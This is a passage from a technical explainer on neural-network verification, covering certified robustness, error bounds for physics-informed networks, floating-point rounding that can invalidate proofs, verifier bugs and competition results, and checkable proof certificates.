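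The loss is much larger for images. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 smooth units and penalised large derivatives during training, but its product of norms was still 236. If each of the 784 pixels may change by 0.006, the Euclidean change can reach 28 × 0.006 = 0.168, and the correct class's score would have to lead by 56 to prove that the classification cannot change. With softmax probabilities, that lead corresponds to odds of about 10²⁴ to 1. Local limits increased the average distance proved safe by a factor of 6.14, so a lead of about 9 would typically be enough.

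A global limit on the slope can work if training keeps it small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports on an MNIST network with ReLU units trained this way. Assuming exact arithmetic, the check accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.3, which includes every change of up to 0.0107 per pixel. The check takes milliseconds. For the 6×100 tanh network, the best verifier proved 65 of 100 images at a smaller ε of 0.006, though the two networks differ in more than their training.

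### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed network, like the one trained on Zubov's equation, approximates the solution of a differential equation. Here its inputs are a time t and a position x, and its output u is, for example, a temperature or a speed. Training reduces the residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation, at sampled points. The networks are usually small. They usually use tanh because the residual often contains second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network.

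A standard example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. The residual of a network u is

r = ∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x²

for t between 0 and 1 and x between −1 and 1. The solution starts as −sin(πx) and stays at zero at both edges.

Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, developed ∂-CROWN to prove a limit on the residual over the whole region. The second derivative is the hardest part. If h = tanh(z), and primes stand for derivatives with respect to x, then

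h″ = (1 − h²)·z″ − 2h(1 − h²)·(z′)²

so the error in the first derivative enters squared and the formula repeats in every layer. ∂-CROWN first bounds the pre-activations with CROWN. It then encloses the first and second derivatives of tanh between lines, as CROWN does for tanh itself, and works through the layers to obtain linear bounds on the network's derivatives. To save time, it reuses the stored bounds on each pre-activation instead of substituting all the way back to the inputs every time.

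Products such as u·∂u/∂x need another step. If v ≥ v₀ and w ≥ w₀, then (v − v₀)(w − w₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

vw ≥ v₀w + w₀v − v₀w₀

The right side is linear, and three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. Bounds computed over the whole region are still loose, so ∂-CROWN repeatedly splits the box with the largest gap between the proved bound and the sampled values. Eiras and colleagues used 2 million splits for each residual.

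| Equation | Tanh hidden layers | Largest r² in a million samples | Proved limit on r² | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

On a laptop, the Burgers network took 13 minutes to train and three days to verify. Nearly all of the verification time went into the derivatives. Proving the bound on the error at the starting time took two minutes. On the same network, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds, ∂-CROWN proved r² ≤ 13, auto_LiRPA's general method proved r² ≤ 178, and intervals proved r² ≤ 2,780. The three-layer network should be easier than all four networks because it has fewer hidden layers, so the recursion is shorter.

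A proof is worth having because random sampling can miss regions where a network fails. For the diffusion–sorption network, which models pollutants spreading in groundwater, the largest r² was 0.0011 across 10,000 random samples but 21.09 across a million.

### From the residual to the true solution

A network with a small residual nearly satisfies the equation but may still be far from the solution. Consider u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0, whose solution is zero. A network with the correct starting value and a constant residual of 0.001 reaches 2.2 by t = 1, because the equation amplifies every error. For u′ = −10u, the same residual leads to an error of only 0.0001. Eiras and colleagues state that their framework gives no guarantee on the distance to the solution. For Burgers' equation, they found that the residual and the distance to the solution fell together during training, but they measured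 both only at sampled points.

The missing piece is a theorem about the equation itself, of the form

distance to the solution ≤ C₁ · (error at the start) + C₂ · (size of the residual)

with known constants. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, work out such constants for the heat and wave equations and apply them to tanh networks of any depth. They multiply the network by a factor such as x(1 − x), which makes it exactly zero at the edges, so no error arises there. For their one-dimensional heat equation, C₁ is about 4.5 and C₂ about 4.8. If the starting error and the residual both have a root-mean-square size of 0.001, the network is within 0.0093 of the true temperature at every time, also in the root-mean-square sense.

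One method bounds the residual's average size by dividing space and time into cells. It computes the residual and its slope at the centre of each cell, then adds a worst-case allowance for the residual's curvature. Because the residual contains second derivatives, this allowance requires bounds on the network's derivatives up to the fourth order. The uncertainty shrinks with the square of the cell size, but the number of cells rises from 250,000 in one space dimension to 67.5 million in two and at least 500 million in three. Such large numbers are practical because each cell needs only a direct calculation. However, the average can be small even when the residual is large in a small area, whereas ∂-CROWN's bound on the residual holds at every point.

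*Learn and Verify* (2026) avoids the constants for ordinary differential equations, which have one independent variable. For u′ = f(t, u), it trains one network to stay below the solution and another to stay above it. If the lower network starts no higher than the solution and its slope never exceeds f, it can't cross the solution. The same argument applies to the upper network with the inequalities reversed. Interval arithmetic checks both slope inequalities, and the gap between the networks bounds the error at each time. Lyapunov proofs also rely on an inequality, so Liu and colleagues' network did not have to solve Zubov's equation exactly.

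Other recent work computes both lower and upper bounds on the error, which shows how much of a large upper bound is real error. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) does this for problems on regions with complicated shapes by extending the problem to a simpler region where fast solvers work. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) gives error intervals at individual points, but for piecewise linear networks on a mesh, not tanh networks.

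Another approach is to check each prediction rather than the network. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) does this for the electric field around a heart catheter. The solver must supply a voltage field and a current that exactly conserves charge, and a separate program uses the mismatch between them to bound the error. For networks that predicted the coefficients of a few precomputed fields, the guaranteed intervals were at most 0.0021% wide inside the training range and 0.3% to 25% wide outside it. Statistical intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time missed it in all 14 tests outside that range. For networks that predicted the field at every grid point, the guaranteed intervals were valid but too wide to be useful, because small errors between neighbouring points become large errors in the slope.

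## From real numbers to the program that runs

All the proofs so far concern the theoretical network, the function that the weights define in exact real arithmetic. The deployed program rounds almost every intermediate result. According to Murray, verifiers including α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and NNV do not account for this rounding. Suppose a verifier has proved the digit network robust around some image, and an engineer then exports the network from PyTorch and runs it on another machine. The proof still applies if the program's outputs cannot differ from the exact ones by more than the proof's margin allows.

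### Where the two differ

PyTorch uses single precision (float32) by default. This format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so one addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

| Part of the program | How it can differ from the theoretical network |
|---|---|
| Weights | Trained float32 weights are exact, but converting them to a shorter format changes them |
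| Order of addition | Rounded sums depend on the order, which varies with the library, the processor and the number of images in a batch |
| Fused operations | Some processors multiply and add with one rounding instead of two |
| Precision | float16 keeps only 11 significant digits |
| Export to ONNX | The file names the operations but doesn't fix the order of the arithmetic inside them |
| Tanh | Each maths library approximates the curve in its own way |

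Converted weights are the easiest difference to handle, because the verifier can prove the property for the new weights. The order of addition is harder. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluated from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Precision can also change without notice, since one PyTorch setting lets recent Nvidia GPUs round the factors of a matrix product to 11 significant bits even though the tensors remain float32.

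Such differences can change a verdict. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from the verification competition into C. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the known counterexamples still worked in the C version.

### How accurate tanh is

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires square roots to be correctly rounded, meaning that the result is the representable number closest to the exact value. It only recommends this for functions such as tanh. A float32 function of one variable has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, did so for 13 libraries. They measure errors in ulp, the gap between neighbouring floating-point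 numbers, so a correctly rounded result is off by at most 0.5 ulp.

| Library | Largest error of float32 tanh (ulp) |
|---|---|
| GNU libc 2.42, AMD LibM 5.1, LLVM 20.1.8 | 0.500 |
| Intel 2025.2.1 | 0.514 |
| Apple 15.3.2 | 0.817 |
| Microsoft 2022 | 1.27 |
| ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD graphics processors) | 1.41 |
| CUDA 12.8 (Nvidia graphics processors) | 1.82 |
| Musl, Newlib, OpenLibm, FreeBSD | 2.19 |
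| Arm Performance Libraries 25.07 | 2.59 |

Tanh stays below 1, where one ulp is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, so even the least accurate routine is off by less than 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the routines don't all return the same numbers, and an update can change their results. In the previous year's edition, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2024) measured 2.19 ulp for GNU libc 2.40. Some libraries also choose different code at run time depending on the processor.

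The comparison doesn't include PyTorch, which may use a routine of its own on a CPU. A user can run the same exhaustive test:

```python
worst = 0.0
for start in range(-2**31, 2**31, 2**24):
    bits = torch.arange(start, start + 2**24).to(torch.int32)
    x = bits.view(torch.float32)
    x = x[x.isfinite()]
    worst = max(worst, (x.tanh().double() - x.double().tanh()).abs().max().item())
```

The result applies to one machine and one version of PyTorch. The reference values come from tanh in double precision (float64), which also has errors. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, February 2026) lists tanh among four standard functions that no tested library rounds correctly in that format. These errors are far too small to matter for this test.

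### How far the digit network can drift

When a program adds n numbers one after another, each addition multiplies the running total by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The first number goes through all n − 1 additions. *TAO* (2025) derives from this that the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) · Σᵢ|xᵢ|

Each term in a weighted sum is also rounded after multiplication, which raises the factor to about nu. For the 784 pixels, the rounding error is therefore at most about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ (784 × 2⁻²⁴) times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This bound holds for any order of addition and for fused operations, which round less often.

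The earlier estimate for PyTorch's initial weights puts the sum of a unit's absolute weights at about 14 in the first layer and 5 in each of the other two. In the worst case, every pixel is white (value 1) and every tanh unit outputs ±1. Tanh never enlarges an error in its input.

| Stage | Inherited error | New error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-activations | 0 | 0.00066 | 0.00066 |
| After the first tanh | 0.00066 | 0.00000016 | 0.00066 |
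| Second pre-activations | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| After the second tanh | 0.0033 | 0.00000016 | 0.0033 |
| Each score | 0.0165 | 0.00003 | 0.0166 |
| Difference between two scores | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |

If the correct digit leads by more than 0.033 throughout the region in exact arithmetic, it also leads in the deployed program, regardless of the order of addition or which tanh library from the table is used. A proof that the lead is only positive, or above 0.01, does not guarantee this. The extra requirement is small, since a lead of 0.033 between two digits corresponds to softmax probabilities of 50.8% and 49.2%. Subtracting 0.033 from the final biases of the `margins` network built earlier, with `last.bias.data -= 0.033`, lets a verifier prove the required lead directly.

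Trained weights have other sizes, so the allowance has to come from the actual network:

```python
def rounding_limit(net, x_max, u=2.0**-24, tanh_error=2.6 * 2.0**-24):
    size, err = x_max.double(), torch.zeros(len(x_max)).double()
    for layer in (net[0], net[2], net[4]):
        W, b = layer.weight.data.double().abs(), layer.bias.data.double().abs()
        k = (W.shape[1] + 1) * u
        z_err = W @ err + k / (1 - k) * (W @ (size + err) + b)
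        size, err = torch.ones(len(z_err)).double(), z_err + tanh_error
    return z_err
```

`x_max` holds the largest absolute value of each pixel in the region. The function returns one limit per score, and the lead required between two digits is the sum of their limits. The function ignores overflow, which is not a risk with numbers of this size, and underflow, where a result is too close to zero for the format. Some programs replace such results with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off, but the error is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ per operation.

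Almost all of the 0.033 comes from the 784-term sums, not from tanh. The true error is normally much smaller. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13, and accounting for this alone reduces the limit to about 0.005. If a program adds the terms in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each term goes through only 10 additions instead of up to 783. This reduces the first layer's factor about seventyfold, but the smaller factor is valid only if the program adds in that order. If rounding errors behaved like independent random numbers, they would grow with √n instead of n, but the resulting limit would be only probabilistic.

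Precision matters far more than any of this. In float64, the same calculation gives an allowance of 6 × 10⁻¹¹. In float16, the first pre-activations alone could be off by more than 5, so the worst-case analysis is useless. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, which is more accurate. Murray leaves that combination to future work.

### Properties without a margin

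A monotonicity proof doesn't carry over as easily, because it also compares inputs that are almost equal. Manino and colleagues illustrate this with SoftSign, the S-shaped function x/(|x| + 1), which always rises in exact arithmetic. In float32, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003, the next larger number they test.

In the two-input network solved by hand, y rises with x₁ at a rate of at least 0.74. A float32 version can be off by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at each of the two inputs being compared, so an increase in x₁ of more than about 4 × 10⁻⁶ cannot lower the computed output, but a smaller one might. A correctly rounded tanh is monotone, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the network also has no negative weights and the order of addition is fixed, every step of the program preserves order, so the whole program is monotone.

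Counterexamples very close to the limit are just as ambiguous. The 2026 verification competition runs each proposed counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool still earns full points for a counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

### When a sound verifier misses a real output

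A program may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, for instance because parallel processors finish at different times. It then has a set of possible outputs for each input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, call a verifier practically sound if its bounds hold for every output in that set. They prove several results about the simplest case, a sum of known numbers:

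- Interval arithmetic that rounds outwards always encloses the exact sum. It also bounds the smallest or largest computed sum if it follows the order of addition that produces it.
- If the program may use any order, there are numbers and an order for which the interval misses a possible result.
- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always produce the smallest result.

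An interval computed by adding numbers in one order can miss the result of adding them in another. In float32, adding 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ in that order gives 2 without any rounding, so the interval contains only 2. A program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones next loses both to rounding and returns 0. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard in general.

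CROWN and DeepPoly offer no protection, because for a sum of known numbers they reduce to interval arithmetic. The paper proves similar results for zonotopes, another kind of enclosure. All of this also applies to tanh networks, since every layer computes sums. But if the program always adds numbers in the same known order, interval arithmetic that follows that order and the program's precision is sound for it.

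To test existing tools, the researchers added components to a convolutional ReLU network for MNIST that change its answers when the precision or the order of addition changes. The modified networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. One of them, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

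Ten verifier configurations were tested on 100 images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono and three settings of β-CROWN with branch and bound. None detected the dependence on precision. Of three networks that depend on the order of addition, all ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected a harder one, and none detected the hardest. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested, though it could in others.

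In 2021, Jia and Rinard had already found inputs, almost exactly at distance ε from a decision boundary, for which rounding contradicts a robustness proof. Zombori and colleagues demonstrated a separate problem the same year by building a network that misleads a verifier through numerical errors in the verifier's own calculations.

These attacks require someone to tamper with the weights. In Murray's experiments on three normally trained ReLU networks, rounding produced false proofs only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε, a search found no ordinary 8-bit image that contradicted a proof for a test image. Murray then altered the biases so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. The MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, but 24 of its 9,549 robustness proofs were false. On CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the proofs were false.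 Verification that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones, but a rounding limit like the one calculated above can, because it grows with the sum of the absolute terms.

### Adding a proved allowance

Murray's own method adds such an allowance to the Lipschitz check. If the correct class leads by m in the computed output, and L limits how fast that lead can change, the check requires

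m − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within distance ε of the image. Both are needed because L describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the proof has to relate the computed output to the exact one at both the image and its neighbour. A larger L could not replace these bounds, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are. The method also checks that no number overflows, and Murray verified the theory in the proof assistant Rocq.

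The table shows the share of test inputs certified in float32. For the last column, the method also runs each input in float64 and uses the measured difference to tighten the allowance. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| ReLU network | Hidden layers | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
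| MNIST | 8 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 12 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS | 5 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 8 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 8 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, whereas L·ε grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input has a norm 207 times its ε, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network with 62 classes. The two networks have hidden layers of the same sizes, so network size doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

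The theory requires activations that a computer evaluates without rounding, so it doesn't cover tanh. Murray expects a rounded activation to add one term to a bound already proved. The 0.00000016 in the digit network's error table is such a term, so extending the theory to tanh looks straightforward, but Murray's experiments don't include a tanh network.

### Checking the program itself

Other tools account for rounding error during verification instead of adding an allowance afterwards. ERAN's DeepPoly, which supports tanh, widens its bounds at each operation. In float32, this can make almost all proofs fail. In Murray's tests on ReLU networks, DeepPoly's float32 version for graphics processors proved 90.46% of MNIST test images robust and correctly classified, compared with 97.09% under exact arithmetic. On the other four image networks, the float32 version proved at most 0.02%. FMIPVerify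 encodes floating-point behaviour in a mixed-integer program, but its tests used MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

The most literal approach is to verify the C code. A bounded model checker unrolls the program's loops up to a fixed limit and encodes each floating-point operation bit by bit in a logical formula. A solver then searches for an input that violates an assertion. The digit network has 89,400 multiplications and about as many additions, so the formula becomes enormous.

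Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers, including the model checkers CBMC and ESBMC, on 912 small programs with known answers. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so roughly one definite answer in five was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

Eight programs in this benchmark check properties of tanh itself, such as its symmetry and the limits on its slope. Another group contains 20 recurrent tanh networks with 4 to 64 units, each applying the same layer one to four times. A formula sets their weights, so none is a trained classifier. The verifiers did not visibly improve when given the full source code of functions such as tanh.

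### Making the program easier to verify

Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as a whole multiple of a small step, so the order of addition doesn't affect a sum unless the total overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification but don't test it. For the digit network with steps of 2⁻¹⁶, one rounding per sum and a table of rounded tanh values, the earlier calculation gives an allowance of about 0.001 instead of 0.033. The verifier then has to use the converted weights.

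The easiest improvement is to use a correctly rounded tanh. GNU libc, LLVM and AMD now supply one for float32, and the algorithms in the open-source library CORE-MATH come with formal proofs. In August 2026, Zimmermann reported that Intel had begun to offer correctly rounded versions of some functions alongside its default ones. Correct rounding makes every library return the same number for the same input, but it does not control the order of addition, which causes most of the error.

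An engineer who also fixes the order of operations, for example in a single-threaded C program compiled for one processor, gets the same output on every run. Bounds that account for the program's exact order, precision and rounding then hold for the program itself. A new compiler, library or processor can invalidate them, which is one reason authorities ask for evidence from the target hardware.

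## Whether the verifier can be trusted

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) reports that the leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code, so they can have bugs of their own. A "sat" answer comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, but an "unsat" answer comes with no evidence. A bug that makes the bounds too loose only causes the verifier to miss some proofs, while one that makes them too tight produces false proofs that look the same as true ones.

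The yearly competition is a useful test of these programs, but nobody knows the right answers to most of its problems in advance. The organisers can refute a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed when one is hard to find.

### Counterexamples close to the limit

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, because tools round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, since one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct.

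The 2026 rules therefore allow the tolerance of 0.0001 mentioned earlier only on the output. The input has to lie inside the region exactly.

In the two-input network solved by hand earlier, y never exceeds 1.16209, so the property y < 1.16215 is true. A tool that proves it earns 10 points. A tool that reports (0.4, −0.4) as a violation also earns 10, because the output is within 0.0001 of the limit. A tool that reports (0.401, −0.401) loses 150, because that input is outside the square. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a reported violation that relies on the tolerance can no longer make the other tool lose points.

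### What the error count contains

Ladner and colleagues publish one count per tool for "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Each count includes false proofs, false alarms and correct alarms with a defective counterexample.

| Tool | Count | Where | Cause given by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks | A bug made its counterexamples invalid |
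| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | None |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | None |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | None |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance | None |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators | Its "unsat" answers are not sound |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | None |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | None |

Agate is an early version of a new tool, and a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. Its penalties mostly fit this explanation. On safeNLP, 662 properties are false, and Agate has 661 penalties. But the bug can't explain every penalty. Agate also has one on a benchmark of database and network components, where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties. If those proofs are right, Agate was penalized for reporting a violation of a true property, rather than for a false proof.

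The cause is less clear for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 418 of the safeNLP properties, and NeuralSAT got credit for proving 390. So at most 28 of its 86 penalties can be for true properties. In the other cases, of which there are at least 58, NeuralSAT either claimed to have proved a false property or found a real violation and reported it badly. We can't tell which from the count.

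SobolBox samples the network, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and treats them as the limits of the network's output, so its "unsat" is an informed guess rather than a proof. It still got credit for nine proofs on the image generators, where no other tool had more than eight.

A result for vision transformers, a type of image network, also deserves some suspicion. ACT got credit for proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Marabou also reported 100% on a vision transformer benchmark in 2023, and that result turned out to be unsound, though ACT may have a better method for these networks. No tool found a counterexample in 2026, so ACT keeps its score whether or not its proofs are sound. The gap between ACT and α,β-CROWN on this benchmark accounts for 38.5 of the 56 points that separated α,β-CROWN from a perfect total.

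Vibecheck, the runner-up written with Claude Code, does not appear in the table, while nnenum, an older tool from the same university, has 58 entries. Vibecheck's two developers call it "vibe-coded" and mostly used the model Opus 4.8. The tool reported 1,161 counterexamples, which the organisers could check, and 1,947 proofs, which no other tool refuted. This clean record is good evidence that Vibecheck works on these benchmarks, but almost all of them use ReLU, and agreement with other tools is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

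### Benchmarks with known answers

SAT ReLU turns random logical formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into networks with one hidden layer. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means "false" and 1 means "true". Part of the network rules out the values in between, using expressions such as x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. The property to be verified is false exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer on all 100.

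Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* by hiding counterexamples in trained networks. They chose a random point near the edge of each input region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They then attacked each region from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and with a standard suite of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that none of these attacks found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

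Any "unsat" result on such a problem reveals a bug in the verifier, and the benchmark found several. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false properties as proved for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the averaging window as always moving by its own width and gave no warning when it didn't. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the mistake, because they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed it.

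Two of the networks use tanh, with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers, and together contain 18 hidden counterexamples. The 2023 version of Marabou reported all ten false properties of one network as proved. Its developers suspected the interaction with the optimiser Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT did not make this error. None of the tools found any of the 18 counterexamples, so the ones that made no error on tanh either ran out of time or stopped without an answer.

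The 2026 competition used a different version of SoundnessBench, with 60 problems on two ReLU networks. Vibecheck returned 14 proofs and 39 counterexamples without a penalty, while α,β-CROWN returned 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples and received one penalty. The original SoundnessBench networks are public and are a better choice for testing a verifier for tanh.

### A proof that a second program can check

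Benchmarks can reveal bugs but can't show that a particular answer is right. The verifier has to produce a proof of that answer that a much simpler program can check.

Consider a small ReLU network with inputs x₁ and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂)

To prove y < 0.9, the verifier splits the problem into cases by the signs of a₁ and a₂. The record lists the cases and the inequalities to add up in each.

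| Case | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ < 0 | ReLU(a₂) ≤ 0.5a₂ + 0.4, half of x₁ ≤ 0.4, half of −x₂ ≤ 0.4 | y ≤ 0.8 |
| a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ < 0 | x₁ ≤ 0.4, x₂ ≤ 0.4 | y ≤ 0.8 |
| a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0 | twice x₁ ≤ 0.4 | y ≤ 0.8 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right, without using any information about how the verifier found them. The multipliers (1, ½ and ½ in the first row) form a Farkas vector, named after Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

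*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced records of this kind for Marabou. The checker goes through the tree of cases without using division, which makes it less prone to numerical error than the verifier. If rounding has made a record invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning, even when the property is true. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), the tree also holds each tightened bound that Marabou finds during the search, along with a vector that justifies it.

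The checker can have bugs too, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proved that the checker is sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*).

The main drawback of these proofs is their size, since the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. A method that always gave short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, an open question in complexity theory. However, the proofs store many facts that the final argument never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes these, which shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% and adds 7% to 20% to the running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to prove the property for a smaller network, and to prove separately that the smaller network encloses the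 original. This work is still preliminary.

NeuralSAT's proof record is more compact and lists only the cases. For each case, the checker builds the inequalities and uses Gurobi to check whether they have a solution. Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 400 problems with 16 networks of up to several thousand units. It has only 800 lines and accepts proofs from different verifiers, but the user also has to trust Gurobi, a far larger program. The format can describe only piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, and the checker currently supports only ReLU.

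### What tanh adds

Unlike a ReLU unit, a tanh unit still needs enclosing lines after a split, so the record must also justify each line. For the two-input tanh network and the property y < 1.19, this takes two facts:

- tanh(0.8) ≤ 0.665
- tanh(z) ≤ 0.662z + 0.142 for every z between −1.33 and 1.33

Since a₁ and a₂ lie within ±0.8, the first fact puts h₁ and h₂ within ±0.665, and therefore b₁ and b₂ within ±1.33. The line then holds for g₁, and its mirror image holds for g₂. The rest is addition, as before:

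y = g₁ − g₂ ≤ 0.662(b₁ − b₂) + 0.284 = 1.324h₂ + 0.284 ≤ 1.165

A checker can't compute tanh exactly, but it can prove both facts without doing so. The first is equivalent to e^1.6 ≤ 1.665/0.335 ≈ 4.970. Since e^1.6 is about 4.953, the checker can prove this by adding a few fractions from the series for e^x and bounding the remainder. For the line, it has to show that tanh(z) − 0.662z never exceeds 0.142. As with the tuned slopes earlier, the maximum can occur only at the ends of the interval or where tanh has slope 0.662 (z ≈ ±0.665), and the largest value is about 0.1415.

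The same line fails below about −1.6, so the record must include a proof of the pre-activation bounds before any line that depends on them. For the digit network, that means up to 400 lines, two per unit, and a derivation of the bounds for each of the 100 units in the second hidden layer. Each split adds new lines. This takes a lot of bookkeeping but no new mathematics.

### Networks and verifiers in a proof assistant

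A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof with a small core of trusted code. One could write the network into it and prove the property there, but Daggitt (2026) warns that even writing down the network may crash the assistant. Researchers have still built tools to import networks into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and prove properties of them.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in Lean with commands similar to PyTorch's. Lean also checks bounds from outside verifiers, including a version of α,β-CROWN's bounds for ReLU. On 30 robustness problems for fully connected MNIST networks, the checked methods proved 6, while an unchecked program with tuned slopes proved 13. Even the checked results rely on ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot reason about. Lean can use an exact model of float32 instead,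 but in one test with a neural controller, a search that took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took 1,212 seconds with the exact model.

Another option is to prove the method correct once instead of checking every answer. A paper presented at SPLASH 2025, a programming conference, automates such proofs for the mathematical rules behind bound propagation. Such a proof catches a wrong formula but not a mistake in the code that applies it.

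A proof about the code can also rest on a wrong assumption. The false robustness proofs that Murray obtained by altering a network's biases came from a formally verified certifier. The certifier's correctness proof was valid but assumed exact arithmetic. The Rocq proof behind Murray's own method covers rounding, but the experiments used separate, unverified Python code for ReLU networks. Generative AI helped write both the proof and the Python code. Rocq checks proofs regardless of who wrote them, so Murray had to audit only the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. Vibecheck's "unsat" answers come without a proof, so it lacks this safeguard.

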